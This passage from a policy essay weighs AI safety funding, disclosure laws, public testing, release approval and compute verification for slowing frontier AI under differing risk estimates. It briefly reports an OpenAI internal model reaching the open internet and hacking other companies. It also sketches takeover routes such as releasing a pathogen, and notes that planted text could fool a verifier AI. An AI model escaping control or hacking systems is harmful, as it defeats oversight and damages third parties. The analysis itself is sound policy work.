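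People who think the risk is low will object that this test is too easy, because the money could be spent on other things. Coefficient Giving, for example, has set aside $175 million in 2026 for projects recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the charities that help people most per dollar. Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000, so that $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To do as much for the 8 billion people alive today, $1 billion of research would have to lower the risk by 0.0025 percentage points. That is 1/400 of a 1% risk, 1/4,000 of a 10% risk and 1/36,000 of a 90% risk.

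On Jones's baseline assumptions, $1 billion removes about one part in 84,000 of the risk, so the health charity would be the better use of the money even if the risk were 90%. But Jones built his curve for spending on the scale of whole economies, and the first few billion dollars in a young field could easily do far more than it implies. The curve also has almost no diminishing returns at realistic budgets, with the last dollar of a $290 billion programme doing 99% as much as the first.

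Suppose instead that each doubling of total spending removes the same share of the risk, so each extra dollar does less than the one before. The table shows the total budget at which the next dollar would do just as much good if given to the health charity. The shares in the first column are invented.

| Risk removed by each doubling | Baseline risk 1% | Baseline risk 10% | Baseline risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
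| 2% | $12 billion | $115 billion | $1,040 billion |
| 0.2% | $1.2 billion | $12 billion | $104 billion |
| 0.02% | $0.1 billion | $1.2 billion | $10 billion |

The best budget is nine times larger at a 90% risk than at 10%. Only in the bottom row does this affect whether to cut or increase today's $1.85 billion, with someone at 10% cutting it and someone at 90% increasing it. At 10%, more spending beats the health charity if doubling the budget removes more than about 0.03% of the risk. At 90%, the threshold is about 0.004%. Most people who take the danger seriously would expect a doubling to exceed both thresholds, though nobody has measured its effect.

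Attempts to estimate what an extra grant achieves are still a long way from measuring risk. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) examines what would happen if each of 18 funding proposals received none, some or all of the money it asked for. For a proposal from Transluce, a group whose tools can be used to evaluate AI models, the forecast was about whether a leading AI company or a government institute would document using those tools in an official evaluation. That is a sensible thing to forecast, but it gives little indication of how much such an evaluation lowers the chance of catastrophe. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* adds that small grants make less difference to researchers who have recently received large institutional funding.

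The objection that the money has other uses is strongest against research that matters only if AI systems try to take control. Work on protecting AI companies from theft, or on preventing misuse, would be useful even if a takeover is very unlikely.

### Money may outrun good projects

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on expanding its work, and it expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. One of its grantmakers makes the same point in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), estimating that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and that the money would otherwise usually sit unused for another year.

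A commenter found this puzzling and named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some good groups want a wider mix of funders, others are waiting for a review, and some could use more money productively but with a return below what Coefficient Giving requires. This last reason describes diminishing returns, which have set in at a budget hundreds of times smaller than Jones's headline result would justify.

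The shortage may ease as the field grows. Coefficient Giving argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would more than double this year's total funding for the field. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public, but suspects that many safety funders have so much of their wealth tied to AI that a crash would reduce their giving. One person he consulted suggested this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

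This problem affects new organisations most, because each one needs a founder and a grantmaker with the time to find that founder. Established groups that run large experiments can spend money faster because they can buy computing power.

### Some safety research speeds up AI

Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Suppose a research programme directly removes 2% of the risk of catastrophe but speeds up AI development enough to raise the risk by 3%. The risk ends up about 0.9% higher in relative terms, whether it started at 10% or 90%. A higher estimate of the risk only makes this harm larger, so it is no argument for this kind of research. People with low estimates may mind less, since they also expect faster AI to bring its benefits sooner.

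Funders can reduce the problem by choosing work that companies have little commercial reason to do, or that helps defenders more than attackers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes the second approach for hacking skills. The company suspects that detecting attacks and hardening systems mostly help defenders, while exploiting flaws and evading detection mostly help attackers. It invites researchers to test whether training can improve the defensive skills without much improving the offensive ones. The problem seems greatest for methods that make models more obedient or reliable, because they also improve the product.

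Funding can also go wrong by strengthening the wrong organisation. A commenter on the grantmaker's post thought Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

### Research may come too late

People with very high estimates of the risk often expect advanced AI soon and think alignment is very hard. If a research programme needs ten years and dangerous AI arrives in three, the programme removes none of the risk, however much money it gets. On this view, research is worth funding only alongside a policy that slows development.

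That goes too far for research that pays off quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Even pessimistic guesses can justify a lot of spending. The commenter who disagreed with Christiano thought a thousandfold increase in effort might remove 20% of the risk. A thousand times this year's grants would be about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of one year's US GDP. If the baseline risk were only 10%, removing a fifth of it would be worth around $68 trillion to Americans alone. The main obstacle is that nobody could find a thousand times as many good researchers in a few years.

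Theoretical work and ambitious attempts to understand how models work internally are the most likely to produce results too late. Researchers disagree about whether to fund them anyway. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complains that jobs and funding favour unambitious problems. One reply argues that mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, has probably been bad for the field overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful.

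### More than now, but how much and on what?

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% can agree that funders should spend more than they do now, provided both expect that doubling the spending would remove at least a few hundredths of a per cent of the risk, after accounting for side effects. They have much less reason to agree on a total, because their best budgets could differ ninefold even if they hold identical views about how effective the spending is. Whether either of them should support spending as much as 1% of GDP depends on how much that would reduce the risk, and nobody has tried funding the research at that scale.

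Funders who put the risk at 10% may also want different research from those who put it at 90%. Funders at 10% see strong rival uses for the money, so they have reason to favour projects that would be valuable even without an AI takeover, such as better security. Funders at 90% who expect advanced AI soon have more reason to fund work that can finish in time and the technical tools that a slowdown would need.

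## Transparency rules, public testing and stronger defences

Private funders can pay for safety research without a new law. Governments also have cheap options, such as requiring AI companies to disclose how they manage risk, running their own tests of AI models, and preparing computer networks and health services for attacks that use AI.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published 23 policies meant to hold up whether the risk of catastrophe is high or low. Its report examines *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter in which employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow development. The letter's premise is that AI systems will soon do the work of building better AI systems, and that this is dangerous. The think tank finds good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but much less evidence on how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous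 it would be. In a shorter version of the report, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm.

### Screening for low regret

Given that uncertainty, the Institute for Progress proposes that any measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
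- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The cost criterion matters most here. It requires c in the break-even formula to be close to zero, or negative if the measure saves more than it costs. When c is zero, the break-even probability is also zero, so any reduction in risk makes the measure worthwhile. This test is stricter than passing at 10%, because the measure must also be tolerable to someone who thinks there is almost no danger.

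None of the five criteria requires a measure to reduce the risk by a minimum amount, so a measure could meet them all and still do almost nothing for someone who puts the risk at 90%. Because it costs so little, it would still be better than inaction, unless it took the place of a stronger measure.

The table applies the cost criterion to seven of the proposals. The dollar figures come from the think tank, and the other entries are rough judgments.

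| Measure | At a 10% risk | At a 90% risk | Cost if the danger is negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of risk management | Exposes careless companies | Mostly evidence for stricter rules | Staff time at a few large companies |
| Incident reports | Help companies learn from each other's failures | Could give the warning that makes governments act | Paperwork and some false alarms |
| Whistleblower protection | Deters companies from hiding dangers | Could reveal a dangerous internal project in time | Close to nothing |
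| Public testing centre | Checks what companies claim | Helps only if officials can act on the results | $84 million a year |
| Hardening of software | Limits attacks by criminals and hostile states | Also obstructs an AI that tries to spread | Probably below zero, since ordinary hacking falls too |
| DNA synthesis screening | Closes an easy route to an engineered pathogen | Closes one of many routes to takeover | Checks and delays for laboratories |
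| Pathogen monitoring | Gives earlier warning of an attack | Little help unless the catastrophe involves disease | $80 million a year, less the gain from catching natural outbreaks |

### Disclosure as a way to buy information

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) shows how a disclosure law works. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These companies must publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no standard for those methods and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

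Developers must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models, every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

A disclosure law probably does little to make a model safer directly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents such a law as a response to a dilemma. Governments may entrench bad policies if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure gives them better evidence for the next decision.

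Much of the law's value therefore comes from the information it reveals. In the earlier invented example, learning the true risk was worth 5.5% of the value of a good outcome. A disclosure law with a one-in-fifty chance of revealing that risk in time would be worth about 0.1% of the same value. For comparison, 0.1% of US GDP is about $29 billion a year, far more than a handful of companies would spend on reports.

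The law loses this part of its value if governments would never adopt a moratorium or any other costly policy. Someone already certain that the risk is 90% would still have good reason to want the reports, because the reports might persuade people who put it at 10%.

Transparency also appeals to people who are wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

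The Institute for Progress wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents, publish the documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. It would leave more detailed figures to voluntary disclosure, including how much research companies delegate to AI and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. This limits the burden, but someone who puts the risk at 90% could reasonably object that these figures are the most likely to reveal a dangerous acceleration.

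Existing laws don't require companies to disclose some serious incidents. An OpenAI model used inside the company reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose this, according to the Institute for Progress. Voluntary reporting is also inconsistent. CalMatters (2025) cites a Stanford group's finding that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents.

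Whistleblower protections are useful when a company's own reports leave something out, but how useful they are depends on who qualifies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. A law could be worse than none if it encourages people to speak up and then fails to protect them.

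### A public testing centre

Company reports are more useful if someone can check them. In the United States, the obvious candidate to do this is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for a staff of 184. Under its proposal, some of the staff would work inside AI companies, and CAISI would have direct access to a senior official. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has suggested $50–100 million.

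An $84 million budget costs each American about 25 cents a year. At the same value of $10 million per life used for safety research, ten years of this spending would pay for itself if it removed one part in 400,000 of a 10% risk or one part in 3.6 million of a 90% risk. At a 1% risk, it would need to remove one part in 40,000. If the danger proved negligible, the government would have gained expertise on hacking and biological risks that it needs anyway.

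The money may do less than this suggests to address the dangers behind the highest estimates. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, Khan (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI's ability to improve itself. A testing centre could therefore produce good evidence about hacking and very little about takeover. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI also couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A small, slow centre would then have almost no effect, which is an argument for a larger budget.

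### Defences that work whatever the takeover risk

Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm that prevention fails to stop. To build it, the Institute for Progress proposes a three-year national effort to use AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. It also proposes using AI to translate old code into a programming language that rules out whole classes of errors. One reason it gives is that Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones by only about eight months, so restricting American models gains little time.

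For biology, the think tank wants a law requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. The $80 million a year for pathogen monitoring would pay for genetic sequencing of samples from travellers, wastewater and patients. The think tank concedes that as of mid-2025 AI had no significant measured effect on novices' ability to create biological weapons. But models have improved since then, and defences take time to build.

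People who doubt that AI will take over can support all this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means. Their main answer to catastrophic risks is resilience. They favour early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because such limits are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. Screening orders at a DNA supplier, by contrast, works no matter who built the AI model or whether its safeguards held.

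A short calculation shows why people can agree on such defences while disagreeing about takeover. Suppose engineered pandemics carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, and AI takeover is a separate risk with probability t. Without any new defence, the chance of a good outcome is (1 − t) × 0.98. A defence that halves the pandemic risk and gives up a share c of a good outcome is worth having if

(1 − t) × 0.99 × (1 − c) > (1 − t) × 0.98

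The factor (1 − t) cancels, so the defence is worth having if c is below about 1%, whether the takeover risk is 8% or 90%.

The size of the benefit depends on t, the risk of takeover. If that risk is 8%, the defence adds 0.92 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. If it is 90%, the defence adds only 0.1 points, because the takeover usually happens anyway. Safety research is more valuable when the risk is higher, so people with low estimates have the most reason to prioritise resilience.

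The two risks may not be separate. An AI trying to seize control might release a pathogen or break into data centres, and the same defences would hinder it. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people will probably think it could find another way to take control.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) explains that companies underinvest in resilience because they bear the costs while everyone shares the benefits. He proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. He accepts that prevention still comes first for existential risk, which seems right because recovery from extinction is impossible.

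### The law in December 2026

New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, except that Illinois also makes large developers hire an independent auditor. California added two auditing laws in September 2026. Xinhua reports in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) that one sets criteria for verification organisations and the other creates a registry of auditors by 2029. Neither requires AI companies to be audited, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, and no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

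The European Union requires more than disclosure. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. For AI regulated as a product, the Act relies on the manufacturer's own declaration of compliance. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts this with a US draft from June 2026 that would require an independent assessment.

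Congress has not passed a comparable law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish testing for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

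The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside companies, require models to meet government standards, and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

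### Approval before release

Requiring approval before release is not robust, unlike disclosure, testing and better defences, which leave developers free to release their models. An approval requirement can delay every advanced model, including harmless ones, and it gives officials power over a technology that much of the economy uses.

The table gives the break-even probability for several invented versions.

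| Share of a good outcome given up | Removes 10% of the risk | Removes 30% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% |
| 3% | 24% | 9% |
| 5% | 34% | 15% |

A fast, well-run system that affected only a few models might be worth having even if the risk of catastrophe were 10%, but a slow one that caught few dangerous models would be worth having only at 50% or 90%.

Misuse of the approval power could matter as much as delay. Suppose approval gives up 3% of a good outcome, removes a tenth of the risk, and carries a 2% chance that a government uses its control over AI to entrench itself permanently. If such entrenchment is as bad as any other catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe at which approval breaks even rises from 24% to 34%. The Institute for Progress wrote its criterion about misuse to rule out this sort of regulator. It recommends the FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties and declines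 to discuss the bill's broader powers.

People who think catastrophe is likely have doubts about approval too, because a model can be dangerous before release. If the main threat comes from AI systems doing research inside a company, a check at release comes too late. The SAFE AI Act would have testers examine models before internal use as well, which would probably reduce risk further but cost more. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem, but emergency orders to halt development would be available almost at once.

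A small pilot study illustrates how a search for low-regret measures can pass over such powers. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 capabilities a government might have in a range of AI crises. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability scored well if it often helped and didn't do serious harm to others. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored highest, and most of the other rules gave a similar order.

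The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while the power to contain a deployed AI system came first, at 32%. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and they don't put much weight on the exact order. But the pattern makes sense, because powers that could stop a catastrophe often have serious downsides if used when there isn't one.

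Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If officials are going to delay some releases anyway, the alternative to an approval law is informal approval without published criteria. A law that made those decisions faster and more predictable could then have few drawbacks, and people who put the risk at 10% might accept it.

### Do the rules favour large companies?

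Rich companies can bear compliance costs more easily. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditing laws because they might add to a patchwork of conflicting rules, while OpenAI supported them. A sceptic could see OpenAI's support as a sign that such rules protect the leading companies.

The usual reply is that the laws exempt small firms. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The original FRONTIER Act also tied its requirements to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

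Khan thinks audits and tests could still act as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to reach the frontier. How much this matters depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. She suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier companies, and that it might be faster and more independent than private assessors. If the government also paid for the assessments, the burden on a newcomer would be much smaller.

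### Can disclosure reassure people falsely?

A company that writes its own safety plan, reports on it and decides what to redact can make itself look safer than it is. Moses says companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

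Outside audits help less if the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own plan. Khan recommends filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions. Without such checks, a disclosure law could raise the risk of catastrophe by making officials relax more than it makes companies improve, which would be bad at any estimate of the risk and worse at a high one.

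### Could weak rules crowd out strong ones?

People who estimate a very high risk of catastrophe often think disclosure laws are far too weak. That alone is no reason to oppose one, since a small reduction in a 90% risk is still worth having. They have a better objection if the law displaces a stronger measure.

Congress could override state laws directly. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would override state laws. Khan warns that state laws could disappear before the federal tests that should replace them exist. This objection applies even if the risk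 of catastrophe is low, because a federal law that removes 2% of the risk but cancels state laws that remove 3% leaves people less safe. None of the three proposals now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

A weak law might also prevent a strong one from passing, if legislators then consider the problem solved. Whether that is bad depends on the estimate of risk. Suppose a disclosure law has almost no downside and removes 1% of the risk, while the strong policy is the hypothetical moratorium, which gives up 30% of a good outcome and halves the risk. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90%, the disclosure law does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of the moratorium by more than about three percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks the moratorium is a mistake, so preventing it would count in the law's favour.

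There is little sign of such displacement so far. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Illinois then added the mandatory audits that California and New York had left out, and members of Congress have since proposed much stronger powers. AI also became more capable and caused more serious incidents over the same period, so the early laws may have had little to do with the push for stronger ones.

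## Monitoring compute and preparing the means to slow down

A government may learn from disclosure laws and public testing that AI has become dangerous, but to slow development down, it would also need to know who has the most advanced chips and what they are doing with them. If a rival country had to slow down too, each side would need a way to check on the other. Governments can build these tools without deciding to use them.

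### Why chips are easier to follow than software

Anyone can copy a program, but a frontier AI developer needs many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A register could therefore track each new chip from a handful of factories to the data centre where its owner installs it. The Institute for Progress wants the US Commerce Department to build such a register from chipmakers' sales records.

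Chips already in use are harder to account for, but the research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It also identified large data centres that hold about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

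### What monitors can check in 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that computing power has many more harmless uses than the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track. Monitors would therefore need to know where chips are and what they are computing, as well as how many there are.

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. If the server gets the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to reveal diversion, such as location signals or inspections. An industry group called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of that group,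 privately told a congressman that it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Congress is negotiating the bill as part of its annual defence package. The blogger Laiba Rehman, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), objects that its inspections would be "periodic" and might be announced in advance, which would give smugglers time to hide the evidence. The bill would also give officials up to a year to impose the requirement.

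Workload reports would show how many chip-hours a company uses for research, training and serving customers. Cloud providers already collect much of the necessary data for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log all their workloads and publish audited totals. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat during a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Nobody has yet tried this at a frontier company.

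Power meters could help test such reports. Training makes many chips work in step, which produces large peaks in power use, while answering users' requests tends to draw power more evenly. The meters are simple, but a company might disguise its training, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published figures on how often other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, would look like AI on a meter.

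A spot check repeats a small sample of a data centre's computations and compares the results. Like a tax audit, it can deter cheating without covering everything. The hardware company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. A more speculative idea is to have a trusted AI system read a rival's secret records, report only whether it found a violation and then lose its memory of them, but the rival might plant text to fool it.

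Satellites can already find large data centres without the owner's cooperation. One study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten detected every data centre in its sample using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Finding sites that small would take informants, intercepted messages and sales records. Even a large site might escape notice if its owner worked hard to hide it.

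### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The employees who signed it warned that automated AI research could move too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

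More than 1,200 people had signed the letter within about a day, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

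*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects reactions that show why people with very different estimates of the risk might want the same tools. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, thought the wording far too mild. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers in a similar dispute over a bridge would close it at once.

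### What it is worth to be ready

Ball's argument is about option value, the benefit of being able to act later if evidence of danger arrives. An invented example shows how large this benefit could be.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 90% or 2%, and we don't know which. Someone whose overall estimate is 10% must then think the dangerous case is about 9% likely. Suppose also that slowing down halves the risk but gives up a tenth of the value of a good outcome. If a good outcome is worth 1, slowing down in the dangerous case raises expected value from 0.10 to 0.55 × 0.9, or 0.495, a gain of 0.395. In the safe case, it lowers expected value from 0.98 to 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, a loss of 0.089. Because the safe case is ten times as likely, slowing down immediately would be a mistake at this estimate.

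Suppose a clear warning arrives a quarter of the time in the dangerous case and never in the safe one. A government with the tools ready can wait, then slow down only if the warning comes. Being ready is then worth 0.09 × 0.25 × 0.395, or about 0.9% of a good future. The table leaves out the cost of building the tools.

| Choice | Estimate 10% | Estimate 50% | Estimate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slow down | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
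| Be ready and wait for a warning | 0.909 | 0.554 | 0.199 |
| Slow down at once | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.495 |

The Institute for Progress estimates that an ideal cluster for testing verification equipment would cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas 0.9% of US GDP is about $260 billion a year. If preparation sacrificed 0.1% of the value of a good future, it would be worthwhile for anyone who puts the overall risk of catastrophe above about 3%.

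Someone who puts the risk at 90% has little reason to wait. They already think this is very likely the dangerous case, and three times out of four the warning wouldn't come. They still need the tools for slowing down, but they want to use them now. In this example, slowing down at once beats waiting at any estimate above about 22%.

The chance of a warning is a guess, and monitoring could change it. If workload reports raised it from a quarter to a half by showing that AI research was speeding up dangerously, being ready to slow down would be worth twice as much, provided the warnings came early enough to act on.

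### Building the tools

The Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. It wants CAISI, the government's testing centre, to lead a consortium with AI companies that would fund research, share test hardware and build a data centre designed for verification from the start. It also proposes a contest in which teams run real AI workloads on small clusters and make mock agreements about them. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that others had cheated.

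In the meantime, US intelligence agencies would learn to locate and watch foreign data centres on their own, in case governments want a deal before the technology is ready. A slowdown that covers only American companies may not need new technology, since the government can threaten them with legal action.

Better verification could also reduce the harm done by slowing down. Today an international deal might require mass inspections or the closure of data centres, which would stop harmless uses along with dangerous ones. With targeted checks, companies could stop the riskiest research and keep serving customers. Suppose the invented slowdown then sacrificed 5% of a good outcome instead of 10%. The risk of catastrophe above which slowing down immediately beats doing nothing would fall from about 18% to just under 10%. Verification research could therefore make a slowdown worthwhile across the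 whole range from 10% to 90%, although the next section's doubts about slowing down would still apply.

### Why a pause gets harder to verify

AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Everyone may be safer if all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks falling behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

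The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader. This learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress, but there is less to learn as the gap narrows. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up.

In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both pause for that long. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. A leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead, but a mutual pause lowers the risk to 7% if it lasts 24 months and to 2.3% if it lasts 36.

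These figures assume that the first country whose AI surpasses human scientists in every field ends the danger from the other country's programme. If the other programme remains dangerous, the risk is 99% in a race, 94% after a one-year pause by the leader and 79% after a two-year mutual pause. Gan also took the high starting risk from the group behind *AI 2040*, so the model shows what follows from a high estimate but provides no evidence for that estimate.

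In the model, both countries stop improving their AI systems during a pause but keep adding chips, with computing power assumed to double every six months. The later a follower starts cheating, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up, so the leader has less time to notice and respond.

Whether a country gains by cheating depends on its chance of getting caught. In the example, a country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 3.2 from cheating successfully. It gets 1.0 from an open race, and the same if it cheats and its rival catches it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%. As the time available to catch a cheater shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%.

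| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average months inspectors can take to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

Faster inspections cost more, and each country in the example would pay for inspections that expose cheating within 18 months on average, but not for faster ones. After month 18.9, the monitoring the pause needs therefore costs the countries more than they gain from it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to at least month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the limit moves to month 25.5. More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the original cost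 of monitoring.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The general point is more reliable because it follows from chips accumulating while the gap in AI ability stays fixed. A cap on new chips would slow that accumulation.

Deterrence also leaves a risk that someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% may not accept. A country that cheats anyway has a 32% chance of getting caught and a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for at the start of the pause.

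How long the agreement works also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The example assumes they see a 40% risk. If they see 80%, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a deadly race. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. The agreement then works only until month 10.4. If governments see a 28% risk, they gain too little from a pause to pay for much monitoring, and the agreement works for only the first few days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 5.3 months. Cheaper verification may therefore matter most when governments think the danger is modest.

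### Surveillance and misuse

A government that can find dangerous AI projects could use the same system to spy on critics or favour friendly companies. Some ideas involve watching people as well as chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists tracking important AI researchers and monitoring their computers among the capabilities that would let governments intervene suddenly.

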